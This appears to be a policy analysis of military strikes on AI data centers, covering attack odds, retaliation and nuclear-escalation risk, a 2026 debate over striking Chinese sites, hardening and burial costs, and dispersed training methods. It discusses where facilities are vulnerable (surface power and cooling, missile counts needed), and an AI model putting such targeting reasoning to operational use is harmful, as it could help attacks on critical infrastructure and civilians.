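Stopping a rival that is close to its goal is much harder. Suppose the rival can finish a decisive model with the compute of only three of the 40 sites, and can move the work to whichever sites survive. If the attacker has a 90 percent chance of disabling each site, at least three will survive 78 percent of the time. The rival may also have chips at sites the attacker left off its list. An attack that destroyed nine-tenths of the known sites could therefore fail to stop the rival.

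An attacker that knew exactly where the decisive work was happening could send far more weapons to those few sites, but the developer could move the work before the weapons arrived.

### Retaliation as a limit on what an attacker can do

Russian refineries recovered whenever Ukraine's attacks eased, and a state that lost its data centers would also start to rebuild. An attacker that wanted a long delay would have to repeat its strikes for months or years while its rival fired back at its bases, ships and aircraft.

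Small losses add up over a long campaign. An attacker that loses 5 percent of its bombers on each mission and cannot replace them has about 60 percent left after ten missions, or about 35 percent if it loses 10 percent each time. The United States has not built a B-2 since the 1990s. Its successor, the B-21, is in production, but replacing a lost squadron would take years.

The defender can also retaliate against the attacker's AI effort. Suppose China somehow destroyed half of American compute, and the United States then destroyed 80 percent of China's. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of each country's share before the attack, the American advantage would grow from about 7:1 to 18:1. China's relative position would be worse than before it attacked, so attacking first would make little sense unless it expected the United States not to retaliate.

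Even if the United States came out ahead in an exchange of strikes on data centers, it could still lose badly, because many of China's shorter-range missiles can hit the Taiwanese chip plants on which the American AI effort depends. China might hesitate to strike the plants, because it claims Taiwan as its own territory and gets smuggled chips from them. But it would have less reason to spare them if it had just lost its own AI data centers.

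China could also retaliate without crossing the Pacific by attacking American data centers abroad. Balents (2026) reports in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* that after hitting the Amazon sites in the Gulf, Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a target list of dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American firms. Iran could not hit the American mainland, so it threatened American companies where it could reach them, and China could do the same with many more weapons.

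Fear of the consequences may prevent an attack. Delaney thinks China could reasonably expect fierce retaliation for a strike on American soil, especially if the United States had publicly committed to responding. He adds that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack might look more aggressive than the attacker intended. If the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on data centers would seem less extraordinary, but more of each side's weapons would already be in use.

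In May 2025, India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, hit each other's air bases with missiles and drones during four days of fighting before agreeing to a ceasefire. This is some evidence that a short exchange between nuclear-armed states can stay conventional. But a campaign to suppress a rival's AI effort would last far longer, and the victim might believe its survival depended on the technology under attack.

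### Telling a conventional missile from a nuclear one

Radar and satellites can track an intercontinental missile in flight but cannot reliably identify its warhead, so a country under attack usually learns what the missile was carrying only when it lands. Delaney writes that China's long-range missiles do not seem to allow a strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. He thinks this could make China especially reluctant to use them.

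In 2006, the Bush administration proposed putting conventional warheads on some of the United States' submarine-launched Trident missiles, but Congress declined to pay for their deployment, largely because Russia might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack. An attacker could announce beforehand that its missiles were conventional, but it would lose surprise, and the victim would have no strong reason to believe the announcement.

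Shorter-range weapons cause less alarm, but an attack with them could still be mistaken for a nuclear one, because stealth bombers and some cruise missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Some of China's land-based missiles can too, and the United States would want to destroy Chinese launchers to protect its bases in Asia. If some of those launchers had nuclear warheads, China might conclude that the United States was trying to disarm it. The Pentagon believes China is moving toward a policy of launching nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming weapons land, which would leave its leaders little time to find out whether that conclusion was right.

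Either country could reach the other's AI sites with nuclear weapons. Delaney's list of possible Chinese measures includes conventional missiles and nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and ends with nuclear explosions high above the United States that would damage electronics across much of the country. He thinks such explosions could set AI development back by years. But they would be a nuclear attack on a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, so a government would consider them only if it feared its rival's AI more than nuclear war.

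### The 2026 debate about striking Chinese data centers

The idea reached a wider public after CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* on August 27, 2026. Its main author was Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration. The controversy was over its recommendation of an exercise on when and how to stop China from building human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report also recommended diplomatic channels with China and preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China got it first.

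Of the options he discussed in the report, Stokes called strikes the most dangerous and the most likely to lead to war, according to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. He was less worried about cyber sabotage, which he thought "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", as quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*.

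At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including strikes on data centers that trained or ran a Chinese AGI. He was urging them to prepare for a decision, not calling for strikes now. He also acknowledged that such measures could draw the two countries into all-out war, 愛傳媒 reports.

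William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, said that attacking data centers over how China might use them in the future would be extremely reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers. His objection also raises a practical difficulty, because American planners might have no clear moment at which to act and no separate AGI project to attack. CNAS itself warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither a single event nor observable, and finds that AGI is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley.

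Hu, writing as a private citizen, replied in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026) that China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war. He wrote that it should first hit American military bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, and also hit targets in the United States with conventionally armed intercontinental missiles. He estimated that each missile would cost a few hundred million yuan, or tens of millions of dollars, and said China could easily afford this. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, a number the Pentagon expects it to pass by 2030.

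Neither man was speaking for his government. The two governments were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety for mid-September, according to 愛傳媒, which cites Reuters. But Hu's proposal shows how much easier it is to retaliate than to disable an AI effort. A few missiles landing on American soil would carry out his threat. Disabling 160 buildings would take at least 320 missiles, even if each had a 70 percent chance of success. China had about 400 intercontinental missiles in all, according to the Pentagon's 2024 report. It keeps those to deter a nuclear attack.

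## Air defense, hardened buildings and underground data centers

A government can harden its data centers, meaning make them more difficult to damage, even though it cannot move them out of a rival's reach. Passive defenses, such as walls, spare equipment and burial, limit the damage a weapon does when it hits. Active defenses shoot down or jam the weapon before it hits. Most of these measures cost little compared with the chips they protect, but the cheap ones work mainly against drones. Even a deeply buried data center needs power lines and cooling equipment at the surface.

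The first phase of the UAE's planned AI campus will have a capacity of one gigawatt and cost $30 billion, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Most of that is probably for chips and other computing equipment. The costs and times in the table are rough judgments for a campus of that size.

| Measure | What it helps against | Cost compared with the campus | Time to add |
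|---|---|---|---|
| Spare equipment and fire separation | Long outages after any attack | Under 1% | Months, or years for large transformers |
| Nets and screens | Small drones | Under 1% | Weeks |
| Local air defense | Drones; some missiles if the defender buys expensive systems | Under 1% for drones, about 4% for missiles | Months for drones, years for missiles |
| Reinforced buildings | Drones, fragments and near misses | A few percent | A year or more, unless part of the original design |
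| Deep burial | Most conventional weapons, but only for what is underground | At least 7%, plus extra cooling | More than three years |

### Spare equipment and fire separation

Spare transformers, pumps and cooling units shorten the outage after an attack. Ten large transformers at $5 million to $10 million each would cost at most a third of 1 percent of the price of a $30 billion campus. An owner with a spare could avoid the wait of more than two years for a new power transformer. The spare has to be far enough from the original that one fire cannot destroy both.

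Fire-resistant walls can confine a fire to one data hall. If each hall has its own cables and water pipes, firefighters can cut the power to the burning hall and leave the others running. Architects can include these features cheaply in a new building, but the owner of a working data center would have to shut down halls one at a time to reroute the cables.

### Nets and screens against drones

Within a week in October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Industry sources expected replacing the damaged equipment to take up to six months, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). Operators began putting up anti-drone nets.

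Russia's digital ministry then approved recommendations that sort critical data centers into three categories. The top category covers sites where damage would disrupt government functions for an hour or more. The ministry wants new sites in this category built underground or in bunkers, and existing ones made less visible from the air and protected by several layers of defense, including electronic jamming. These measures could raise data center companies' prices by as much as 10 percent, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026).

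A net can catch a small drone or set off its warhead a few meters from the wall. A heavy drone may tear through the net, and a cruise missile will. Solid covers stop more, but cooling equipment needs a large flow of air, so the owner cannot fully enclose it.

### The cost of shooting drones down

An expert quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) asked who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could take out. One such drone would be very unlikely to destroy most of the chips, but it could cause an outage that costs far more than $5,000.

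Stopping drones can also cost far more than the drones. A Patriot interceptor, the main American missile for defending a site against aircraft and shorter-range missiles, costs about $4 million, so firing two at a $55,000 drone costs about 145 times as much as the drone. Ukraine has brought the cost down with small interceptor drones that sell for a few thousand dollars. Two of these at $5,000 each cost less than a fifth as much as a $55,000 drone.

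A defender deciding whether to fire should compare the price of the missile with the damage it is likely to prevent, not with the price of the drone. If a drone that gets through does $30 million of damage on average, and a $4 million missile has an 80 percent chance of stopping it, firing saves an average of $20 million after the price of the missile. The cost ratio matters more for which side runs out first. Lockheed Martin delivered about 600 of its newest Patriot interceptors in 2025. At two per drone, a year's production would stop about 300 drones, as many as the Ukrainian company Firepoint can build in three days.

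Large attacks also get through good defenses. Two independent layers of defense that each stop 80 percent of drones let through 4 percent, so a wave of 100 has a 98 percent chance of getting at least one drone through. A third layer of the same quality cuts that chance to 55 percent. A campus with air defenses therefore still needs fire walls and spare parts.

Missiles are harder to defend against. In 2023, Ukraine used Patriots to shoot down Russian Kinzhal missiles, which Russia calls hypersonic. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore too sweeping in ruling out any defense of above-ground sites against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. But a new Patriot battery costs about $1.1 billion with its missiles, and the US Army has only around 60. Placing one at each of 13 campuses, the fewest that could hold half of American compute, would take more than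 a fifth of the Army's batteries.

Patriots would also be of little use against the weapons most likely to threaten the American mainland. They cannot stop intercontinental missiles. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to do that, which it built to counter a small North Korean attack. Nets, jammers and cheap interceptors would be more useful against drones launched from inside the country, provided that someone on site is legally allowed to use them.

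### Who may stop a drone over the United States

The owner of an American data center may not shoot down a drone. Guidepost Solutions' *Navigating the SAFER SKIES Act* explains that private companies may not jam drones either, and that interfering with one in flight is a federal crime for them. Until recently, only federal agencies such as the Defense Department and the FBI had explicit authority to interfere with drones, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats*.

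The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the fiscal year 2026 defense authorization law, extended similar authority to state and local police who complete federal training, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions*. Under a rule in force since July 1, 2026, certified agencies may detect threatening drones but need a more advanced certificate to disable them, according to HSToday's *New Federal Counter-Drone Rule Gives Local Police and Corrections Agencies Authority*.

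Few police forces can use the new power yet. By July, only 46 agencies had staff trained to stop drones, and a single FBI center in Alabama provides the training. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) call this a bottleneck in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. They also warn that the rule leaves it unclear whether a site's owner may use radio receivers to detect drones. By late December 2026, a year after the law's enactment, the attorney general must report on whether police can fully protect critical infrastructure. If they cannot, the report must recommend how to extend the authority to owners, as Blanco notes on the Chamber's website.

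Data center owners may soon find it easier to get a flight ban over their sites. A private company currently needs a government sponsor to obtain one. In May 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed letting companies in 16 critical infrastructure sectors apply directly, according to Venable's *FAA Releases Section 2209 Proposed Rule on Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026). A ban would help police recognize a suspicious drone but would not deter a foreign saboteur.

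The American military has concentrated on protecting its own sites. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) describes an October order to speed up the use of counter-drone systems for the Pentagon's forces, installations and assets. *US agencies form 'whole-of-government' pact to counter drone threats* (Singsit, 2026) reports that five federal departments agreed in November to coordinate their counter-drone operations. Neither step puts air defenses at commercial data centers.

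In a war, the armed forces could defend any site they chose, so the legal limits matter most in a surprise attack like Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers. Drones launched nearby could reach a data center within minutes, before soldiers or trained police arrived.

### Reinforced buildings

Data centers already have some protection against car bombs and intruders, including blast-proof windows, strong doors and vehicle barriers. Protection against missiles "has not been the top priority," a security consultant says in Jones (2026), *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*.

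Thick concrete walls and roofs can stop fragments, small warheads and the blast from a near miss. Ukraine has built concrete shelters around dozens of large grid transformers. These work well against drones but cannot reliably withstand a direct hit by a heavy missile. A heavy roof needs stronger columns and foundations, so it is much easier to include in a design than to add to a finished building full of servers.

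### What it costs to go underground

New bunkers in the United States cost more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as building above ground, according to a bunker developer whom Jones interviewed. At that price, an underground shell the size of a Manhattan block would cost about $200 million, not counting energy, cooling or servers.

A one-gigawatt campus needs about 2.2 million square feet if 10 megawatts of chips take up 2,000 square meters. The shell would cost at least $4.3 billion underground and about half that above ground, so burial would add roughly 7 percent to a $30 billion campus. The true figure is probably higher, because most of the developer's clients want sites smaller than one block. Hendrycks and colleagues give a much higher total, but theirs is for the world's largest supercomputer and includes the computing equipment.

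Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. The developer estimates that an underground site would take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years above ground, a smaller difference than Hendrycks and colleagues expect. If a state's compute grows 3.3-fold a year and burial makes every new chip start work a year late, the state sets itself back a year without being attacked. Burying only a fifth of new chips, with the same wait, would set it back between six and seven weeks.

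The Gulf strikes have made some governments consider paying for such protection. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for a five-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains. The redesign also included interceptors, jamming equipment and probably blast-resistant concrete. The first phase would go ahead mostly as planned, with some added protection, and the rest would probably be spread over several places.

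These reports are credible but do not describe a final decision. The sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a new plan or what it would cost. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review. In Russia, the telecom company Rostelecom is considering building underground data centers with the mining company Nornickel, according to ServerNews' *«Ростелеком» намерен строить дата-центры под землёй для защиты от БПЛА* (2026).

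### Existing underground data centers

Companies have run data centers in mines, bunkers and tunnels for years, but these are much smaller than a frontier campus. The figures below are approximate.

| Site | Setting | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Pionen, Stockholm | Former civil defense bunker | About 1.5 MW |
| Swiss Alpine data centers | Former army bunkers | Probably under 10 MW each |
| Green Mountain, near Stavanger, Norway | Former NATO ammunition store | About 25 MW |
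| Tencent, Guizhou, China | Tunnels dug into a hillside | Perhaps 100 MW |
| Lefdal, Norway | Former olivine mine | About 200 MW when full |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, for comparison | Above ground | 1,246 MW for computing alone |

The Tencent figure is an estimate based on the site's design capacity of 300,000 servers and the 300 to 400 watts that an ordinary server draws. Lefdal already houses Norway's newest national supercomputer, so AI chips can run inside a mine. But even when full, the mine would have about a sixth of the power of Colossus 2.

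### Getting the heat out

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a one-gigawatt data center has to remove a gigawatt of heat for as long as it runs. Rock conducts heat far too slowly to absorb it, so air or water has to carry it to the surface. The heat carried away per second equals the mass of air or water moved per second, times the heat needed to warm each kilogram by one degree, times the rise in temperature.

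Air that warms by 15°C would have to flow at about 55,000 cubic meters a second. At a brisk 10 meters a second, it would need openings with a total area of 5,500 square meters, most of a soccer field. Water is much more practical. If it warms by 10°C, the site needs about 24 cubic meters a second, as much as a small river, which could flow through pipes with a total cross-section of about 8 square meters.

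The cooling water has to release its heat somewhere. The Lefdal and Green Mountain data centers use cold water from Norwegian fjords. A site in a desert or far inland would need large cooling towers or fans in the open air. An underground reservoir could replace them only briefly, because one day's heat would warm about 690,000 cubic meters of water (about 275 Olympic pools) by 30°C.

A buried data center also depends on the surface for power. Its grid connection comes from outside, and underground backup generators would need air and an exhaust. An attacker could therefore shut the data center down without reaching its chips. But the owner would still have the chips and could restart as soon as it restored power and cooling. With spare equipment, that might take weeks, as long as the attacker did not return.

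### What happened at Fordow

The best evidence about how well depth protects a facility comes from Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant about 80 to 90 meters inside a mountain. In June 2025, American bombers dropped 12 of the largest conventional bunker-busting bombs on it. Each bomb weighs 13.6 tonnes and can reportedly reach a depth of about 60 meters before exploding, though hard rock would probably reduce that.

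President Trump said the attack had "obliterated" the plant. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency found that the bombs had sealed entrances but not collapsed the underground buildings. The CIA's director then cited new intelligence that Iran's nuclear program had suffered severe damage, and Israel's atomic energy commission said the plant was inoperable. Rafael Grossi, head of the UN's nuclear agency, said the plant's centrifuges were no longer working. Satellite images showed holes in the mountain but not the halls beneath, and UN inspectors had not been back inside by the end of 2025.

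These accounts disagree mostly about how badly the structure was damaged. The halls may well have survived, but there is much less doubt that enrichment stopped. The halt in enrichment does not establish how long the attack delayed Iran's program.

AI chips might survive such an attack better than centrifuges did, because they have no moving parts. A centrifuge spins so fast that a sudden shock or power cut can wreck it. But a gigawatt of chips at Fordow's depth would be easier to shut down, because it would need far larger connections to the surface. An enrichment plant of Fordow's size probably needs a few megawatts at most.

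Few attackers could repeat the Fordow raid at many sites. The United States used 14 of the bombs in the operation, two of them at another site, and public records show that it had received only about 20 by 2015. China is not known to have a comparable bomb, or a bomber that could carry one to the American mainland. Burial would therefore protect an American data center against China better than it would protect a Chinese one against the United States.

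### Whether AI sites should stay vulnerable

Hardening makes an attack less attractive, because the attacker runs the same risk of war but delays the defender's AI effort by less. It also gives the defender's leaders less reason to retaliate hastily, since more of their compute will survive.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that fortifying data centers could undermine MAIM, which depends on the threat of sabotage. A state that made its AI effort invulnerable could bid for dominance freely, and even rumors of a fortified site might alarm a rival. They therefore want formal understandings that neither side will fortify its large data centers. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each remained open to retaliation.

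The nuclear precedent also supports the other side. The treaty let each country defend one missile field, and both kept hardening their missile silos. Strategists generally thought that this made war less likely, because a surprise attack would gain little if the other side's missiles could survive it. The comparison depends on whether an AI cluster is more like a silo or a missile shield. A cluster that survives an attack lets its owner continue the project that the rival fears, which supports the argument made by Hendrycks and colleagues. But the cluster also runs ordinary businesses and perhaps military systems, which any government would want to protect.

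Supporters of MAIM could accept some kinds of hardening. Nets, fire walls and cheap interceptors protect a campus from terrorists and states such as Iran, but a superpower could still destroy it with heavy missiles. An agreement could allow these measures and ban deep burial, but the two sides would have to decide how to treat existing mines and tunnels.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want large data centers to be far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. Some of the biggest sites are close to civilians or troops. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, and the UAE campus is near an air base that hosts American troops, where a strike on the data center could look like a strike on the base. Remote sites would reduce those dangers but make an attack easier for the rival's leaders to justify. This helps MAIM by making the threat of sabotage more believable, but a government that mainly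 wants to avoid an attack may prefer a site its rival would hesitate to hit.

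## Spreading AI training across many sites

A state can divide its chips among many smaller sites instead of armoring one large campus, so that losing a few sites does it little harm. Finished models are easy to run this way because each copy can answer requests on its own. Training is harder to divide because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. Meta already trains its largest models across neighboring buildings, and in 2026 several groups trained smaller models across distant sites. Dividing training usually takes some extra computing, and the amount depends on how fast the links are and how often the sites have to communicate.

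### Why training favors one place

In each step of a training run, the chips divide a batch of data among themselves and calculate how the model's parameters (its weights) should change. They then combine these updates so that every copy of the model is identical before the next step begins. Breakdowns often interrupt this cycle. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B used 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to figures cited by Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*.

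For a model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, a full update is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, and takes 16 seconds to cross a one-terabit-per-second link. A very large cluster might calculate each step in about five seconds, the figure used in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. If the sites stopped work to exchange updates after every step, they would spend about three-quarters of their time waiting. Exchanging updates once every 100 steps would reduce the average transfer time to 0.16 seconds a step and slow the run by only about 3 percent.

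When training is spread across sites, distance matters less than the capacity of the link, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of fiber in about five thousandths of a second. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split it across many. Chips that share a layer have to swap results many times within each training step, too often for them to be in separate buildings. According to Avraham and colleagues, chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second and servers in the same cluster exchange tens of gigabytes. An ordinary internet connection carries hundreds of megabits a second, thousands of times less than the links inside a server.

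### Joining data centers with dedicated fiber

Faster links let a developer keep the usual training method. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a 136-terabit-per-second link between two data centers 83 kilometers apart. At that speed, the 2-terabyte update would take about 0.12 seconds to send. Telecompaper's *DriveNets partners WhiteFiber to deploy logical AI supercluster* reports that DriveNets, which supplied the network, calls this the first commercial cluster of its kind.

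The largest developers have trained models across several data centers for some time. An industry analyst says in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model this way and that Microsoft has signed fiber contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its sites. According to the engineering notes *multicluster training*, Microsoft's network for training across regions carries up to 400 terabits a second, and OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers, which Epoch AI says were 1,000 kilometers apart.

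*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, gives the most detailed account of such training at full scale. It reports that since Llama 4 the company has trained models on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings. Meta keeps the most demanding exchanges within one part of a building, so only 11.3 percent of the traffic crosses between buildings. The links between buildings are at the short end of a range that starts at roughly 10 kilometers. Buildings that close together are probably all within reach of the same attacker, like Amazon's zones in the Gulf.

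Meta now has a peacetime reason to spread its training out further. Li and colleagues write that future models will need millions of chips, more than any single location can get enough power for, so the company must use separate regions, sometimes more than 200 kilometers apart. These long links are less reliable, and Meta loses data packets more than 20 times as often between regions as within a building.

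Slow links also change how a developer should divide the work. In tests where links between buildings had a sixteenth of the capacity of those inside, one arrangement was 28 percent faster for a conventional model, while the opposite arrangement was 49 percent faster for a model made of many specialized parts. A developer that had to move a run after losing a site would therefore need to retune it. Software can do much of the retuning, and an optimizer built by Li and colleagues made training up to 65 percent faster than Meta's production settings in the group's tests and simulations.

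Epoch AI describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run, much larger than any existing cluster, for a model with 72 trillion parameters. The run would be split among 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometers of fiber would join the sites in a ring. Each link would carry 6,000 terabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, and combining the updates would take 0.22 seconds a step. A 100-day run would finish at most five days late. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

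These figures are calculations that assume engineers can keep all 23 sites synchronized. Epoch AI's earlier paper, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, estimated that a distributed American network could get between 2 and 45 gigawatts. The upper end would support a training run about 4,000 times as large as Grok 4's, which Epoch AI ranked as the largest when it made the 10-gigawatt estimate.

### Communicating less often

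The other approach is to have sites exchange results less often. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) gave each of eight groups of chips a copy of a model and a share of the data. Each group trained its copy for many steps before combining its results with the others'. The finished model was as good as one trained in the usual way, and training it took 500 times less communication.

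In DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), the sites combine their changes to the model instead of the updates from each step. If θ is the shared model at the start of a round and θ₁ to θ_M are the versions that M sites have at the end, the average change is

Δ = [(θ₁ − θ) + … + (θ_M − θ)] / M.

The system then moves the shared model in the direction of Δ, with some momentum from earlier rounds, and sends the result back to every site. Later versions send the model in pieces while the chips keep calculating, which avoids a burst of traffic. They can also compress the changes, for example by sending only the largest ones and rounding them.

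The original DiLoCo system had to wait for its slowest site. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, removes that requirement. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, even from a single site, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that drops out can later fetch the current model and rejoin. In the paper's simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, conventional training did useful work only 58 percent of the time, even when it could continue without the broken parts. Training split into eight independent groups did useful work 88 percent of the time.

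Spreading training across many sites helps a defender because the run can continue after an attack. If one of eight equal sites were destroyed, the other seven could carry on at seven-eighths of the speed, and each would have a copy of the model. The defender would need backups of the central program in several places, but that program runs on ordinary processors and needs far less computing power than the training.

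### How much efficiency is lost

Four experiments published in 2026 tested low-communication training over long distances or between separate institutions. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) describes a Google run across four American regions. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a much larger model over the internet on volunteers' chips. Avraham and colleagues did the same, mostly with consumer graphics cards. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a run on three supercomputers.

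| Experiment | Parameters | Sites and links | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard | 12 billion | Four regions, 2–5 gigabits a second | More than 20 times as fast as conventional training on such links |
| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | Volunteers with at least eight data center chips each, on the internet | Scores close to those of Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much data |
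| Avraham and colleagues | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors on the internet | 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster |
| *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* | One small model | Three supercomputers | 6% communication overhead, but clearly worse text prediction |

Training across many sites can use far less bandwidth than conventional training. In a simulation of eight data centers, Google's method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Based on its published settings, each participant in Covenant-72B's training sent about 2 gigabytes once every 30 steps. Without compression, at two bytes per parameter, each participant would have sent 144 gigabytes after every step.

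Evidence on quality is more mixed. Google found no clear loss of quality in models of up to 9 billion parameters, and in one comparison the average test score was 64.1 percent, against 64.4 percent for conventional training. The three-supercomputer run did much worse, with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for training at one site. One likely reason is that the sites rarely communicated. The 6 percent overhead is for synchronizing once every 1,000 steps, which would mean 20 exchanges in a run of 20,000 steps. Google synchronized each piece of its model every 24 steps.

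Losses also tend to grow with the number of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review of earlier research, found that going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so the developer would need about 1.5 times as much for the same result. A simple extrapolation gives 6 times as much for 10,000 sites, and the same curve gives about 2.1 times for 50 sites and 2.8 times for 200. Google's newer results suggest that these estimates may be too high, but test scores are a coarse measure and could hide a moderate loss. A state could also reduce the penalty by joining neighboring sites with fast fiber and treating each cluster as one site.

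All of these models are small by frontier standards. Covenant-72B used roughly a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Internet projects are small mostly because they have few chips, and Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to limit them soon. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes these projects, in which many parties contribute chips, from training that one organization coordinates across several distant data centers. A government dispersing its national effort would be doing the second kind of training, with better chips, better links and no need to guard against dishonest volunteers.

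### Work that is easier to disperse

Training a new model on a huge body of text, known as pretraining, requires the closest coordination among computers. Small experiments can each run within a single building. Another large share of training works by trial and error. The model makes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the best ones. Distant sites can generate the attempts and send them back as text, which takes very little bandwidth. These sites need new versions of the model from time to time, but they can keep working with one that is two to five versions old.

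The AI company Prime Intellect spread the training of INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, across many sites. More than 800 machines generated attempts at problems, using four times as much compute as the chips that trained the model on those attempts. So four-fifths of the compute for that run could have been almost anywhere.

There is much less public evidence on how frontier developers divide their compute. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a 10-gigawatt cluster to go to trial-and-error attempts and generating training data, but this is a forecast, and INTELLECT-2 was a small project. The share that goes to pretraining strongly affects how much extra compute dispersal requires. Suppose dispersal makes pretraining need 1.5 times as much compute and does not affect other work. An effort that uses all its compute for pretraining would then need 50 percent more in total, while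 one that uses a fifth would need 10 percent more. When compute grows 3.3-fold a year, these increases equal about four months and four weeks of growth, respectively.

### What dispersal costs the defender

Every new site needs guards, spare equipment and some protection against drones. The US Army has far too few Patriot batteries to cover 200 data centers. With DiLoCo, every site also holds a complete copy of the model that spies could steal. Avraham and colleagues avoid this by giving each participant only part of the model, but their system was about a third less efficient than a conventional cluster.

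Long fiber routes cross open country and are hard to guard. In a ring like the one in Epoch AI's example, one break leaves every site connected the long way around, but two breaks split the network into separate groups. Conventional training would stop until engineers restored the connection or restarted the run without some of the sites. With low-communication training, the groups could keep working and merge their results later. Crews can usually repair a cable much faster than they can replace a destroyed data center, so an attacker would have to keep cutting it.

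Spreading training across many sites could make construction slower or faster. Epoch AI points out that a developer would have to deal with many local authorities, find skilled workers in many places and get permits for fiber across state lines. But requests for power connections above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months, and smaller sites can use spare capacity that one giant campus could not. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, partly because a future training method might need more communication than distant sites can manage.

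### How dispersal changes the number of targets

Dispersal helps most against an attacker that can hit only a limited number of sites. The table assumes that the defender divides its compute equally among its sites and that the attacker completely disables every site it hits.

| Number of equal sites | Share of compute at each | Sites to hit to remove 80% | Compute left after losing 40 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
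| 10 | 10% | 8 | None (only 10 sites to lose) |
| 50 | 2% | 40 | 20% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 160 | 80% |

Real attacks would not disable every site they strike. If the attacker disables 90 percent of the sites it strikes, it has to strike about 178 of the 200 to remove 80 percent of the compute.

The number of sites can overstate the protection that spreading out gives, because sites differ in size and an attacker would start with the largest. If 20 of the 200 sites held 80 percent of the compute, the attacker would need to hit only those 20. America's compute is already fairly spread out, with about a fifth of it in the five largest campuses.

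Spreading training over more sites also makes each site smaller and harder to find, which would help China more than the United States. If China spread its roughly two million H100-equivalents equally over 200 sites, each would have about 10,000, close to the size below which detection becomes much harder. If the United States did the same, each site would have about 60,000, still large enough to see from above. Chinese chips use more power, though, so their cooling equipment would be easier to spot.

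A fast-growing effort can disperse without moving its existing chips. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and every new chip goes to a small site, about 70 percent of the total will be at small sites after one year and 91 percent after two, assuming the sites are ready on time. Dispersing under attack, as Germany did with its aircraft factories in 1944, would be harder.

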